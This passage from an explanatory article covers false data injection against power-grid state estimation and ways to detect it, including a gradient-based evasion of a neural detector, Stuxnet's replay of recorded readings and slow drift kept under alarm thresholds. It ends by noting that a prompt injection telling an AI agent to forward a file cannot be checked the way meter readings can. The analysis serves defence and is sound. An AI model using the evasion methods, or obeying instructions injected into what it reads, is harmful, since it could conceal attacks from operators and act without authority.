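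All of this depends on changing the lines before the attacker can learn the new H. Lakshminarayana and Yau suggest hourly changes because they estimate that an eavesdropper would need about 500 to 1,000 sets of readings, taken 5 to 10 seconds apart. Collecting them would take between 42 minutes and 2.8 hours, so an attacker at the fast end of that range could learn H before the next hourly change. A larger grid would probably take longer to learn.

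### When the detector is itself a model

A trained neural network can often recognise attacks of the form Hc that pass the residual test. But this detector is another numerical model, so an attacker can evade it. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor, 2025) simulates an attacker who adds a second false vector, Hd, to the first. The total, H(c + d), still passes the residual test. The attacker uses projected gradient descent to find a small d that makes the network classify the readings as normal.

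Their defence replaces the single network with a pool of ten:

1. Copy the original network ten times and randomly change each copy's parameters by up to 10 per cent.
2. Retrain each copy on attacks of a different size, so that the copies make different mistakes.
3. Give some of the copies adversarial training.
4. Let the ten vote on each set of readings, and replace the whole pool at regular intervals.

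A pool with six adversarially trained copies detected 94.2 per cent of the attacks on the 14-bus grid by itself. Chen and colleagues then combined the pool with line changes, retraining the networks for each new H. The table compares this combination with other defences on grids of 14, 30 and 118 buses. The last column covers genuine readings and ordinary Hc attacks together.

| Defence | Evasion attacks detected (%) | Accuracy on other readings (%) |
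|---|---|---|
| Four fixed defences, including adversarial training | 0, 0, 0 | 89.5 to 98.9 |
| Random changes to the network's parameters | 88.0, 91.8, 79.8 | 96.8 to 97.8 |
| An existing ensemble method | 84.4, 72.3, 91.5 | Over 99 |
| Small line changes alone | 9, 2, 5 | 21.4 to 58.2 |
| Small line changes and a pool of networks | Over 99 on each | Over 99 |

The combined defence raised generation costs by 0.1 per cent and needed only one adversarially trained copy. Line changes alone could also detect over 99 per cent of the attacks, but they had to be larger and raised costs by 1.6 per cent.

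However, the comparison gives the moving defences an advantage. The attacker who beat all four fixed defences could track their latest settings, including the networks' parameters. Against the combined defence, the attacker knew only the old H and the original network. The experiment shows the value of keeping the current settings secret, but not how well the pool would work against an attacker who had stolen them.

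Chen and colleagues don't report a separate false-alarm rate, and accuracy is a poor substitute. A detector that never raised an alarm would be right about every genuine reading, so its accuracy would be at least 50 per cent if half the readings were genuine. Accuracy was as low as 21.4 per cent for small line changes alone, so either attacks made up most of the test data or false alarms were common. Either way, an operator can't work out the false-alarm rate from the table.

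If control-room software checks the readings every five minutes, or 288 times a day, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would produce about three false alarms a day, while a rate of 1 in 2,000 would produce about one a week. Real attacks are presumably so rare that almost every alarm would be false at either rate, but operators who have to investigate three a day may stop taking them seriously.

### Stuxnet's recording

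In 2010, security researchers discovered Stuxnet, malicious software that had sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium-enrichment plant in Natanz. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), by the industrial control systems specialist Ralph Langner, describes a version that recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop while it closed valves and let the pressure in the centrifuges rise. The plant's control program and the operators' screens received the recording instead of the real values.

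Stuxnet replayed recorded sensor readings, so its developers didn't need to calculate a false vector. The readings satisfied the physical relations between sensors because the plant really had been in that state, so they would have passed a residual test. But a short loop repeats its random errors exactly, which real sensors almost never do, and a simple program could check for that. An attacker who expected this check could record for longer or add fresh noise.

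A better test is to change something in the system and check whether the readings change as expected. Lakshminarayana and Yau describe earlier work that does this on power grids. The operator alters a line's reactance without announcing it, predicts how the readings should change, and looks for any that don't match. This can expose replayed readings, because they were recorded before the change and don't reflect it.

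Stuxnet is evidence that attackers will falsify measurements to hide physical damage, but not that anyone has used an attack of the form Hc on a working grid. Lakshminarayana and Yau also mention the December 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, which cut off power to many customers for hours. In that attack, the intruders opened circuit breakers remotely, which doesn't require fooling a state estimator.

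### Checks on tables

The feasibility constraints that limit an attacker can also be used to filter out impossible rows. Ben-Tov and colleagues give the example of a web page on which 100 per cent of the links supposedly lead nowhere and 20 per cent lead to other sites, figures that are each possible but cannot both be true.

Rules mined from data can flag many genuine records as false. A bank using a set as strict as the one Ben-Tov and colleagues chose for bank customers would have to review 117 of every 1,000 genuine applications by hand. Rules written by an expert, such as the formula for a monthly payment, should cause far fewer false alarms.

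A careful attacker can satisfy the rules, just as Hc satisfies the residual test. For example, an applicant who asks for a smaller loan and lowers the monthly payment to match still satisfies the payment formula. Some columns, such as declared debt, may have no relation to other columns that can be checked. For these, a credit bureau serves the same purpose as the protected meter.

### Checks on a series

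For a time series, the simplest anomaly detector predicts each reading from the previous ones and raises an alarm if the actual reading is too far from the prediction. The simple load model, which adds 40 per cent of the last hour's change to the latest reading, can serve as the predictor. Suppose its errors have a standard deviation of 4 MW and the utility sets the alarm at three standard deviations, or 12 MW. If the errors follow a bell curve, a year of hourly readings produces about 24 false alarms.

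A sudden jump of 30 MW would almost certainly set off this alarm. An attacker who knows the threshold can instead add 5 MW in the first hour, 10 in the second, 15 in the third and so on. The predictor uses the false readings as its history, so its predictions soon include part of the rise. From the second hour on, the attack adds only 3 MW to the gap between each reading and its prediction. After 24 hours the readings are 120 MW too high, and the alarm has probably not gone off.

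A detector that adds up the errors over time would show that too many were positive, but the attacker could respond by making the false data drift more slowly. More complicated detectors also did poorly in the tests on planted triggers and altered weather data.

Comparing sensors is more effective against slow drift, because a second meter on the same line doesn't drift with the first. With three meters, taking the middle reading limits the effect of a false one better than averaging does. If the meters read 110, 101 and 99, the average is 103.3, but the middle value is 101, close to the truth. This protection fails if the attacker can change a second meter. Raising two of the three by 10 moves the middle value to 110. One intruder may be able to compromise all the meters if they share a network, a password or a supplier.

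### Why text has no residual test

At every bus, the power coming in must equal the power going out. An operator can use this rule and the flow formula to calculate a meter's expected reading from the readings around it, without knowing anything about who might want to change it. No equation can predict the next sentence of an email, because the sender could have written countless others that would be consistent with the rest of the message.

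Text also lacks the redundancy that several meters provide. Two accurate meters on one line must roughly agree, but two colleagues can send different emails about the same meeting. Software could download a web page through two separate connections and compare the copies, which would reveal tampering in transit but not an injection that the page's owner put there, since both copies would contain it.

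An agent can check some claims in a text against other records, such as by comparing a refund request with the order. But an instruction to forward a file is neither true nor false, so it can't be checked this way. A developer can only check whether the sender has the authority to give it.

Numerical data can't always be checked this way. A power grid is a single physical system that many instruments measure at once, but no physical law determines how much a loan applicant earns or how they will spend the money. A lender can check income against payslips or tax records, but it often has only the applicant's word for how the loan will be used, much as someone reading an email has only the sender's word.
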